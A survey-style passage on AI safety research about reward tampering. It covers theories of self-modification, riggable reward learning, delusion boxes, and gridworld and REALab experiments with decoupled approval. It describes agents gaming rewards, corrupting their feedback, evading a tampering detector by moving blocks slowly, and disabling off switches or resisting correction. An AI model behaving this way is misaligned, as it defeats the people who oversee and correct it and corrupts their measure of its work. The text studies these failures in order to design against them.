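In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that agents built to maximize rewards will often pursue goals that conflict with people's, because people's goals are not about rewards. He proposed agents that maximize a utility function directly, and then value learners, which have to learn that function.

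In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues turned the argument about current goals into theorems. They assumed, generously, that an agent can choose any new utility function for itself at every step. They illustrate the danger with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing the right command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

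- A hedonistic agent uses whichever utility function it will have at the time. The constant function gives it the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on each later step. With γ = 0.9, that is 10. The agent types the command, and then has no further interest in chess.
- An ignorant agent uses its current function and assumes that its current policy will continue. Typing the command in addition to a good move makes no difference to its estimate, so it may or may not do it.
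- A realistic agent also uses its current function, but predicts how its modified self would act. It sees that a self with constant utility would play badly, and refrains.

Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The stronger 2016 theorem shows that, whichever optimal policy a realistic agent follows, its self-modifications never reduce its expected utility, as measured by its original utility function. But the theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess program might still alter the software that reports who has won.

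The realistic agent resembles the later TI-considering agent, and the ignorant one resembles the TI-ignoring agent, but the group's opinion of them changed. The 2016 paper treated ignorance as a defect, because an ignorant agent might damage itself. It covered the drawbacks of realism more briefly. A realistic agent resists correction, and if its utility function changes as it learns, it will want to stop learning. It may also stop itself from exploring, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run. By 2019 Everitt and Hutter were recommending indifference for agents that learn from feedback, because an indifferent agent accepts correction.

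The names changed almost as often as the opinions:

| Idea | Everitt's 2018 thesis | 2019 preprint | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging predicted futures by the current reward function | Simulation optimization | Current-RF optimization | Current-RF optimization |
| Planning for the effects of a changed reward function | Corruption aware | TI-aware | TI-considering |
| Planning as if the current function will always apply | Corruption unaware | TI-unaware | TI-ignoring |

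The last change is an improvement, because "unaware" wrongly suggests that the agent lacks information. The 2019 preprint also treated feedback tampering separately from tampering with the reward function or its input. The *Synthese* version includes it under reward function tampering, and replaces talk of tampering incentives with more specific claims about whether tampering is an instrumental goal.

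### Easy and hard wireheading

When the preprint appeared in 2019, several readers on an online forum for AI safety researchers found the main idea familiar. One pointed out that such forums had discussed versions of it for at least a decade. The reader also found it odd to call the solution surprising, since it amounts to turning a reinforcement learner back into the kind of agent that decision theorists had studied all along. Everitt replied that many reinforcement learning researchers do find it surprising, and that they were the intended audience. One of his aims had been to find out whether reinforcement learning could be made safe or whether safe AI would need a different framework. The known solutions were also scattered over many papers with different formalisms, and the diagrams showed which path each solution removed.

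Another reader objected that the paper had solved only what Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, calls the easy problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, the agent seizes control of its reward signal, and the solution is to have it evaluate plans with a utility function instead of predicting the signal. The hard problem arises when the agent has to learn its utility function from human feedback. The agent can manipulate the people giving the feedback, and evaluating plans with the learned function doesn't help if the feedback is corrupt.

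Everitt accepted the comparison and said that the paper should have mentioned it. Demski's easy problem corresponds to reward function tampering in the 2019 sense, and the hard problem to feedback tampering. Tampering with the reward function's input fits neither problem. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of current-RF optimization, but not of the whole paper, which discusses three approaches to feedback tampering. The TI-ignoring design is the simplest of the three. It is also the weakest, because it removes the agent's reason to manipulate people without giving it a reason to prefer the truth.

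A third criticism was that the model separates actions that change the agent's goal too neatly from other actions. On the grid they have their own tiles, whereas in reality they are not clearly marked off from the other actions that change the world. Everitt answered that the labels are only for the analyst, since the agent chooses among ordinary actions and needs only query access to its reward function. This is true of the algorithm, but the state-based assumption still requires some of the same separation, because somebody has to make sure that the function evaluates rocks and diamonds without also evaluating the condition of the machine that computes it.

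### Whether trained agents seek reward

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned a premise that all these designs share, arguing in a post titled *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents need not want reward at all. In common training methods, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations came before it. A robot rewarded for each piece of trash it puts away may simply learn to put trash away. If it later discovers its reward button, it may have no interest in pressing it, because doing so wouldn't put any trash away. And if it never presses the button during training, training can't strengthen a habit of pressing it.

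Everitt and colleagues make a narrower claim than the one Turner attacks. In the 2021 version, they write that they are concerned only with outer alignment, meaning whether the designers would want an agent to maximize the training objective. They set aside inner alignment, meaning whether the trained agent pursues that objective. They had noted in 2019 that an agent's behavior also depends on the training algorithm, the data and even the random seed.

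This answers the objection but concedes part of it. If training doesn't reliably produce agents that maximize their objective, a standard agent may be safer than the diagrams suggest, and a current-RF agent may be less safe, because a network trained on the current-RF objective could still acquire some other goal that tampering would serve. But Turner's argument has little force against the algorithms in the paper itself, which explicitly search for the policy with the highest predicted reward and so optimize reward by construction.

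The experiment with the pushable words can't decide between Turner's account and the incentive analysis, because both predict that the standard agent ends up tampering. On a small grid, an agent moving at random will eventually push the reward word and receive more reward, and training will then strengthen that behavior. The two accounts differ on a more capable agent that understands how its reward program works but has never changed it. The incentive analysis implies that such an agent would gain by tampering if it maximizes reward, while Turner thinks it may have learned to care about something else.

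## Learning the agent cannot steer, and tampering with what the reward function sees

A TI-ignoring agent lets people correct its reward function, but it makes no effort to get a correction. On the grid with the expert and the fool, it learns the right goal only if it happens to meet the expert. An agent that plans for what it will learn would have a reason to look for good feedback, but it might also steer its learning toward a goal that is easy to satisfy.

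### Influence over one's own goal

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the problem with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The goal of becoming a banker pays 10 and that of becoming a doctor pays 1. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on how the parents' answers are related:

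- If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know on what, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't affect. This learning process is uninfluenceable.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable.
- If each parent is independently as likely to give one answer as the other, the chance of hearing "banker" is ½ whomever the child asks. This process is unriggable, because the child can't shift the expected result. But it is still influenceable, since the choice of parent decides the goal whenever the parents disagree.

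Formally, a learning process gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about μ, but μ was fixed beforehand. With independent parents, no such rule exists. In the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", a child who hears the mother's answer is certain of the banker's goal, while a child who hears the father's is equally certain of the doctor's, so η would have to assign both goals to the same world.

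An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its reward function gives 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins instead. The reward functions for a white win and a black win each keep their probability of ½, but the program makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

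Riggable processes are worse, because they can lead the agent to give up reward with certainty by the standard of every goal it might learn. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child who knows both answers still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have given more reward under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of loss if its reward functions are relabeled.

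They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process, possibly over a larger set of environments, leads to the same optimal behavior. The theorem covers the chess program that loses on purpose, so making a process uninfluenceable doesn't make its goals sensible. The rule η can be quite strange. In the version for independent parents, it assigns the world where both parents say "banker" one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

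(Everitt and colleagues describe an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions, which is really the definition of an unriggable one. The two designs they propose meet the stricter condition.)

### Learning the intended reward directly

A direct learning agent treats the intended reward function, Θ*, as a hidden fact about the user. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way. The agent maximizes the expected value of Σ R(S_t; Θ*), and it uses the user's instructions, ratings or demonstrations only as evidence about Θ*. It updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

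P(Θ* | data, states, actions) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(data, states | Θ*, actions).

The last factor is the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if Θ* were a particular function. When the agent compares plans, it has to include what it would learn under each one. An agent that judged every future by a best guess computed from the data so far would again be TI-ignoring.

Suppose the agent on the grid thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds and no rocks, or rocks and no diamonds. Delivering either object before visiting the user has an expected reward of 0. If the agent visits the user first, and the right object then spends 12 steps in the goal area, its expected reward is 12. It therefore goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It doesn't revise its estimate after hearing from a source it knows to be unreliable.

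This agent also has two incentives that the TI-ignoring agent lacked. It has a reason to repair the radio link that carries the user's corrections. If it might later learn that the user wants only a million diamonds, it also has a reason not to start a process that nobody can stop.

The drawback is that the agent may seek information by unwelcome means. Everitt and colleagues mention that it could forcefully interrogate a user who knows the answer but is unwilling to give it. A penalty for interrogation in the intended reward function might not prevent this, because the agent is asking to find out what that function penalizes.

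The design also depends heavily on the likelihood. The agent never observes Θ* or the intended rewards, so it can't learn from experience which answers go with which goals, and the designer has to specify this. Designers often assume that users are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the better an action serves their goal, the more likely they are to take it. A user whom the agent has deceived may not behave this way. If the designer mistakenly gives the expert and the fool equal credibility, the agent may ask both and average their answers. When the expert values rocks at −1 and the fool at 1, the average is 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to avoid putting rocks in the goal area. An agent that becomes too confident in a wrong goal will also treat later corrections as uninformative.

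### Asking what the user would have taught

The counterfactual approach avoids some of this dependence on the likelihood. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If a designer tells an agent to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. The designer could instead refer to what people would have written an hour from now if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but this doesn't change what people would have written if the agent had stayed off.

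In general, the designer picks a fixed policy π and asks what the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed it:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h), summed over all complete histories h.

The result depends only on the environment, so this construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The counterfactual oracle is a close relative.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 12 squares. The father is one step west of the agent's starting point and the mother two steps east. One step north there is money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step south a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks, and gives each goal half weight until then. For the counterfactual agent, the fixed policy walks to the mother, so the right goal is whatever she would say. The table gives the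 value of each agent's best policy after Q-learning:

| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own goal | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, because the goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because either parent would tell it to become a doctor. With independent parents, it asks the father because he is closer.

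The comparison slightly favors the counterfactual agent because it counts the mother's answer as correct by definition. The agent's goal is only as good as the fixed policy, so if the father were right in the first row, the agent would go straight to the money and earn −0.1.

Everitt and colleagues apply the method to the grid with rocks and diamonds. Their agent maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ̃_t), where S_t is the state its actions actually produce and Θ̃_t is the set of parameters that would have applied under a safe policy. If the safe policy goes to the user and stays there, an agent that has learned how the user changes the parameters can predict that the user would have rewarded diamonds. It then gathers diamonds, whatever the actual parameters are. But if the safe policy stood still, the user would never correct the initial mistake, and the agent would gather rocks. In the 2019 version of the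 paper, they suggest training the safe policy in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent, but less competent than a human.

The remaining incentive is again to gain information, this time about what the user would have taught. If the same stable causes drive the user's reactions in the real world and the hypothetical one, the agent can learn those causes from experience, so the designer doesn't have to specify a likelihood. In practice this may save the designer less work than it suggests, because the paper's pseudocode still starts with a prior over intended reward functions and applies Bayes' rule. The computation required is another drawback, because for every plan the agent has to predict both what would happen and what the user would have taught under the safe policy, preferably averaging over many simulations.

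A more serious drawback is that the agent ignores any correction the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the agent's pile of diamonds blocks a doorway and the user lowers the reward for diamonds. Under the safe policy, there would have been no pile and no correction, so the agent keeps adding to the pile. Users will often want to correct an agent because of something it has just done, and these are the corrections this design is most likely to ignore.

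As a backup for both designs, Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent ignore possible changes to its learning process when it plans. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current implemented reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The backup doesn't remove that possibility, but an agent that doesn't plan for such modifications has no reason to exploit it. Designers would still have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

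### Fake diamonds and the delusion box

So far, the agent and its reward function could observe the whole state. A real reward function might receive only a camera image, and the agent can interfere with the image instead of the function. Everitt and colleagues model this on a grid where the agent and the reward function observe only the tiles around the agent. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The view can hold up to four fakes, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. A standard agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

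This is RF-input tampering, in which the agent changes the relationship between the features of the world that matter for the task and the reward function's observations, beyond the range the designers intended. Turning the camera is normally within that range. The definition refers to features that matter for the task because a camera with a picture taped to it still shows exactly what is in front of the lens, but not where the diamonds are.

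Current-RF optimization doesn't help, because the current reward function gives a fake diamond the same reward as a real one. Designers also can't have the agent judge the future by the current relationship between the world and the image, because they can't write that relationship down. It depends on lenses, lighting and the state of the world, whereas a reward function is a program that the agent can run on any input.

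An extreme form of this tampering had appeared in the literature in 2011. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave idealized agents a "delusion box" that runs a program of the agent's choice on each observation before the agent receives it. A reinforcement learner can have the box set its reward to 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

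P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The agent has to be 67 percent sure that the box is real if honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and 91 percent sure if it yields 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is sure enough.

They argue, without full proofs, that two other kinds of agent also use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations programs the box to display success, and one that tries to predict its observations programs it to produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box constantly, because it can't learn much from output it programmed itself.

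A reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. On the grid, the fakes also cover part of the agent's own view, which it may need to navigate. This discourages tampering somewhat, unless the agent and the reward function have separate cameras.

### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and colleagues' first solution gives the reward function the complete history of actions and observations. They show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function can remove the incentive to tamper by giving reward only as long as the history matches that policy. On their grid, such a function would reward an agent that takes one step up, then steps to the right, and then stays put.

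This proves little more than that such a reward function exists. A designer who knew the right sequence of moves could program the agent to make them without using a reward. Designers usually want a reward function that recognizes a finished task and leaves the agent to find an efficient method. The history could still help with that. If it shows that the agent has just stepped on the fake-diamond tile four times, the four diamonds in the image are probably fake. But someone would have to anticipate this trick or train the reward function to recognize it, and a real environment may allow many others.

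History-based rewards also don't prevent tampering with the reward function, because the original function can't penalize an agent that has replaced it. Designers would have to combine history-based rewards with current-RF optimization or uninfluenceable learning.

### Rewarding beliefs

The second solution comes from Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), which uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his mental model of the world, so he avoids delusions that would make the model less accurate. His proposed agent likewise learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model.

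In the second of his two worked examples, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its position for four time steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. While it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. A delusion box could make the agent see anything, but the agent would lose track of the switch and average only 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

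Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about agents in general. The argument also depends on the switch being unpredictable, because an agent with an accurate model of a fully deterministic world gains nothing from further observation. Because the agent learns its model, the designer has to describe the goal in advance (for example, as the health of John Smith) and hope that something in the finished model matches the description.

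Everitt and Hutter raised a different objection in 2016. A utility function that evaluates states of the world can still favor delusion, because one of those states is the agent sitting in front of a sensor stuck at 1. They constructed a function that gives this state the highest utility. Hibbard replied privately that his proposal differs in spirit from such functions. That fairly describes his intent, but the example shows that basing utility on a model isn't enough, because the utility function also has to refer to the right things in the model.

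The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard accepts this in a short defense of the method, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but points out that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea to modern reinforcement learning. Their agent's predictive model condenses the history into a belief state B_t, such as a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward, R(B_t; Θ), depends on this belief state instead of the camera image. A belief state can't contain more information than the history, so history-based rewards can express every task that belief-based rewards can. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related point that utility based on a learned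 model must depend on the entire history because the model does. The advantage of the belief state is that it's compact and contains everything the agent uses to plan.

Changing the predictive model can also change which state the reward function favors. Suppose the old model represents a 90 percent probability of state 1 and a 10 percent probability of state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). The new model lists the states in the opposite order, so it represents the same probabilities as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that returns the first number gives 0.9 under the old model and 0.1 under the new one, although the world has not changed. Under the new model, the agent will try to bring about state 2. Further training could cause such a switch as easily as tampering could.

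A TI-considering agent foresees this and may try to preserve its predictive model, which could mean resisting training that would make the model more accurate. A TI-ignoring agent judges the future with its current model, so it has no instrumental goal to change or protect that model. It also has no reason to make itself believe pleasant things later. If its current model is accurate, it predicts that gathering diamonds will produce more diamonds than arranging to believe in them later.

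The reward function must correctly determine from a belief state whether the agent has finished the task. If it misclassifies some belief states, the agent may be able to get reward by entering them. The belief state must also contain the necessary information. Training a model to predict observations does not encourage it to track anything that could never affect a future observation. On the grid, the agent can clear its lens, and what it then sees will depend on the positions of the real diamonds. Training therefore encourages the model to track them even while fakes cover the view. It would not do so if the fakes were permanent and nothing else revealed the diamonds. Where evidence is available but the agent hasn't looked for it, the designer can withhold the reward until the agent has made it clear that the task is done.

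### The combined design

These solutions work together. Everitt and colleagues' combined agent predicts its future belief states with its current model, evaluates them with its current reward function, and ignores the possibility that either will change. At step k, it maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(B_t; Θ_k), summed over future steps t.

If both the reward function and the predictive model affect the world only through the agent's choices, and the other assumptions hold, neither kind of reward tampering is an instrumental goal.

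Apart from history-based rewards, all the designs use at least one of two strategies. The first is to judge the future with the current version of a variable, such as the reward function, the predictive model or the learning process. The agent's present action comes too late to affect that version. But when the variable changes, so do the agent's preferences, and the designer has to deal with the inconsistency. The second is to base the reward on a hidden variable the agent cannot influence, such as the user's intended reward function or the one the user would have taught if the agent had followed a safe policy. This lets the agent plan for what it will learn, but such variables are harder to specify and take more computation.

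In 2021, Everitt and colleagues still saw the next step as developing practical, scalable algorithms and testing them in environments where tampering is possible. Their analysis doesn't cover harmful side effects, or agents that pursue their own goals, such as curiosity, in addition to the reward. Above all, it doesn't tell designers how to write a good reward function, so the boat in CoastRunners would still circle in its lagoon under the combined design.

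## Experiments with agents that can tamper

DeepMind's experiments on tampering began in 2017, before most of these designs had been developed, and mainly tested standard learning algorithms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight safety problems as grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. On each grid, the agent observes a reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want.

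Two of the grids test reward gaming. In the boat race, modeled on CoastRunners, the agent receives 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 at every step. It can collect the 3 every second step either by going around the track or by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Both strategies give a total reward of 50 over an episode of 100 steps, but only progress around the track counts as performance. In the other grid, the agent waters tomatoes, and its reward is the number that look watered. If it steps into a bucket, they all look watered, which makes the bucket a simple delusion box.

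Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. Both learned to move back and forth on the track and to stand in the bucket, earning high rewards but performing poorly. In a third grid, taking a shortcut incurred a penalty of 30 only when a supervisor was present, and both agents took it whenever the supervisor was absent.

Leike and colleagues expected these failures, since neither agent has any mechanism for avoiding them. The boat race's rewards don't indicate that sailing is better than dithering. They also warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one, and called for richer tests, such as 3D worlds with physics. On the grids, an agent tampers by stepping onto a special tile, so the tests can't show whether it would find a way to tamper in a world without such a tile.

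The grids have since been used to test language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented them as text without telling the models the objective. On the tomato grid, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. In the boat race it looped between two cells, but its observed reward was only 9.43, when perfect looping would have yielded about 25 in the 50 steps allowed. This looks at least as much like confusion as cheating. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored well on a grid about interruption because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. The training results are more informative, because the gap between observed reward and hidden score widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the grids' rewards.

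### Feedback as part of the simulated world

An ordinary simulator computes the reward outside the simulated world and passes it directly to the learning algorithm, so the agent cannot alter it on the way. Kumar and colleagues point out this assumption of secure feedback, which is so standard that researchers rarely state it. Under this assumption, an agent that scores in a strange way has still earned its points from the reward function, and one can always argue that it did what its designers asked.

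REALab, a 3D platform that DeepMind used internally, drops the assumption that the agent cannot tamper with its feedback. The designers still write a feedback function, but the platform stores its output in a register made of two blocks in the simulated room. The distance between the blocks encodes the value. The agent learns from whatever value the blocks show, and it can push, carry or throw them. Moving one block, called the offset, corrupts the next reading, while moving the other, called the base, corrupts every later reading, presumably because each new value repositions only the offset.

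The formal counterpart is the corrupt feedback MDP, or CFMDP. It adds three things to an ordinary MDP: a set of queries the agent can make, a set of possible answers, and a corruption function c. At step t, the agent is in state S_t and submits a query K_t. The user's feedback is δ(S_t, K_t), but the agent observes

c(S_{t+1}, K_t, δ(S_t, K_t)).

If the query is always the agent's own action and δ is the reward function, this is reinforcement learning with a corruptible reward.

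The CFMDP has two gaps, whereas the 2017 model had only the one between true and observed reward. The first is between the intended reward and the feedback function, which a boat circling in a lagoon exploits. The second is between the feedback and the agent's reading of it, which an agent creates by throwing a block. Feedback can also take other forms, such as ratings or demonstrations. The corruption function is still fixed, as in 2017, but it depends on the state that follows the agent's action, which includes the positions of the blocks, so the agent can cause corruption as well as encounter it.

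In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An episode counts as tampering if the register's reading ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

A standard agent that learned from the register tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected an average true reward of 1.0. The same kind of agent with secure rewards averaged 14.8. It disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes even though it had nothing to gain, so that is roughly the rate of accidents.

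### Rating one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues looked for an algorithm that would still learn the task from a register the agent could tamper with. They replaced rewards with approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to plan. It optimizes myopically, choosing the action with the highest expected rating at each step.

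Approval alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because throwing a block can inflate the rating of throwing it. The supervisor could rate every action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait at each step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait by collecting ratings for actions other than the one taken, a variation on the decoupled feedback of 2017. Its policy-gradient version, DA-PG, repeats these steps:

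1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy π, and separately draws a query k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, and the world moves to a new state s′.
4. It reads the supervisor's rating of k from the register. The reading, d, may be corrupt.
5. It changes the policy's parameters θ by α d ∇ log π(k | s), where α is the size of the step. A high reading makes k more likely in future. The action a gets no credit for it.

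Suppose the agent can gather an apple, which the supervisor rates 1, or throw a block, which the supervisor rates 0. Throwing the block adds 10 to the next reading. The policy currently gives each action a probability of ½.

| Action rated | True rating | Average reading if the agent rates the action it takes | Average reading with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Throw | 0 | 10 | 5 |

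In the third column, throwing looks better than gathering by 9. In the last column, the agent throws a block half the time whichever action it evaluates, so both readings rise by 5 and gathering stays ahead by 1.

The general proof is short. Let c_{s′} be the amount that corruption adds in state s′. The expected update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) ∇ log π(k | s)].

The agent draws a and k independently, and the new state s′ depends on a but not on k. The part of the average update due to corruption is therefore the product E[c_{s′}] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. This leaves the average update that the agent would have made with honest ratings. Corruption still makes individual updates noisier, but it doesn't push them in any particular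 direction.

Decoupling works only when corruption adds the same amount to a reading whatever the query was. Uesato and colleagues call such corruption additive and query-independent, and concede that many realistic cases do not meet this condition. If the personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings puts the user in a good mood, all its ratings may rise together, and decoupling removes the benefit. But if it persuades the user that flattery is good service, only the ratings of flattery rise, and the proof no longer applies. This second kind of influence seems more worrying. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method would still help if the agent rarely chose such self-promoting actions, but they do not prove it.

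### A hidden connection between the two draws

The Q-learning version, DA-QL, also loses independence over a training run, even though at each step it draws the action to take and the action to ask about independently. It keeps an estimate of each action's rating and usually picks the action with the higher estimate for both purposes. When the estimates favor throwing, the agent mostly throws blocks and mostly asks about throwing, so the inflated readings go mostly to the estimate for throwing. Gathering gets most of its readings when the estimates favor gathering, and those readings are accurate. Over the whole run, throwing therefore ends up with the higher estimate.

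The solution is importance sampling, which makes larger updates for actions that the agent seldom asks about. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference between the true ratings. They ran each algorithm 100 times on an example with the same ratings and corruption as in the table. The estimates favored the desired action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and no runs with ordinary approval. The feedback function was the same throughout, so it can't by itself determine what an agent has an incentive to do.

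### Results in the simulated room

A broader check used 1,000 randomly generated CFMDPs, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. DA-PG reached at least 80 percent of the supervisor's return in all of them, while policy gradients with ordinary approval did so in 35 percent. These small environments satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the result mostly confirms the mathematics.

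The 3D room is a harder test, because the registers there don't satisfy the additive condition and the agents use neural networks, for which there is no proof of convergence. The main results for Unlock Door are these:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
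| Q-learning with ordinary approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients with ordinary approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning comes from approval and myopic optimization rather than decoupling. The agents with ordinary approval gathered apples until their route took them past a register, then threw or carried it. They didn't go out of their way to reach one, since a myopic agent gains nothing from creating a later opportunity. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and DA-PG disturbed the blocks no more often than the agent with secure rewards. Each figure averages only two training runs, but each approval agent's tampering rate differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs.

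Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, Seek-Avoid. The standard agent tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in 3 percent or less. The supervisor gave lower ratings for tampering in Seek-Avoid but not in Unlock Door. The Unlock Door setup is more realistic, because a human supervisor may not recognize every form of tampering.

When designers rely on detecting tampering, an agent can learn to evade the detector, as the agent with the penalty did. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering and ended the episode whenever it flagged any. The detector missed no episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in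 46 percent of episodes. During training, its designers could easily have concluded that the penalty was working.

The registers affected imitation learning differently. Agents that copied a demonstrator did well with secure feedback, but their returns fell to between a quarter and a half of that level when they received the demonstrator's actions through the blocks. A constant error in the reading doesn't change which of two actions has the better rating, but it can change the number for a demonstrated action into the number for a different one. This form of corruption therefore suits decoupled approval rather well, but one that scrambled ratings might not.

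The supervisor in all these experiments was a neural network. For Unlock Door it came from the agent that had already learned the task in a tamper-proof copy of the room. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of corruption, but it leaves out the difficulty of getting good ratings from people. Decoupling probably makes that harder, because a person has to judge what would have followed from an action the agent never took. Training took about 100 million steps, each with a rating, and a person giving one rating per second would need more than three years without a break. However, Uesato and colleagues mention other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

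### Agents whose actions someone else can change

People can also interfere with an agent's actions, for example by stopping a robot before it drives off a road. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked whether an agent would learn to avoid such interventions. Their modified-action MDP adds one function to the ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without interference, this is just π(a | s). If a supervisor blocks some actions, their probability is zero. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's plans for other situations before letting it proceed. It applies equally to a damaged motor that doesn't carry out the agent's commands.

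In an ordinary MDP, the common learning methods all aim at the same optimal policy. Once someone can modify the actions, they come apart. Many of them learn a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state by adding the reward to the discounted value of what comes next, and they differ in how they calculate that second part:

- Q-learning uses the best next action, even if a supervisor would block it.
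- Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, before any modification.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually happens.
- Evolution strategies don't learn such values. They try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward.

The first two ignore interventions. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the values they would have learned without them. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that these algorithms compute values as if the next action will be optimal and unmodified. They resemble the TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its reward function will never change. The proof requires the agent to experience every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible if a supervisor always blocks an action.

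Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one that affects its present action. It may hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch, but it has no incentive to disguise its policy. Evolution strategies can favor both kinds of behavior because they select policies only by the reward they end up with.

In the earlier off-switch grid of 2017, a supervisor stops the agent in a corridor half the time unless the agent first steps on a button. A2C learned to use the button and Rainbow didn't. Leike and colleagues explained such differences more simply, by whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following (on-policy) or the best possible one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores interventions.

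### A simulation that the agent can fool

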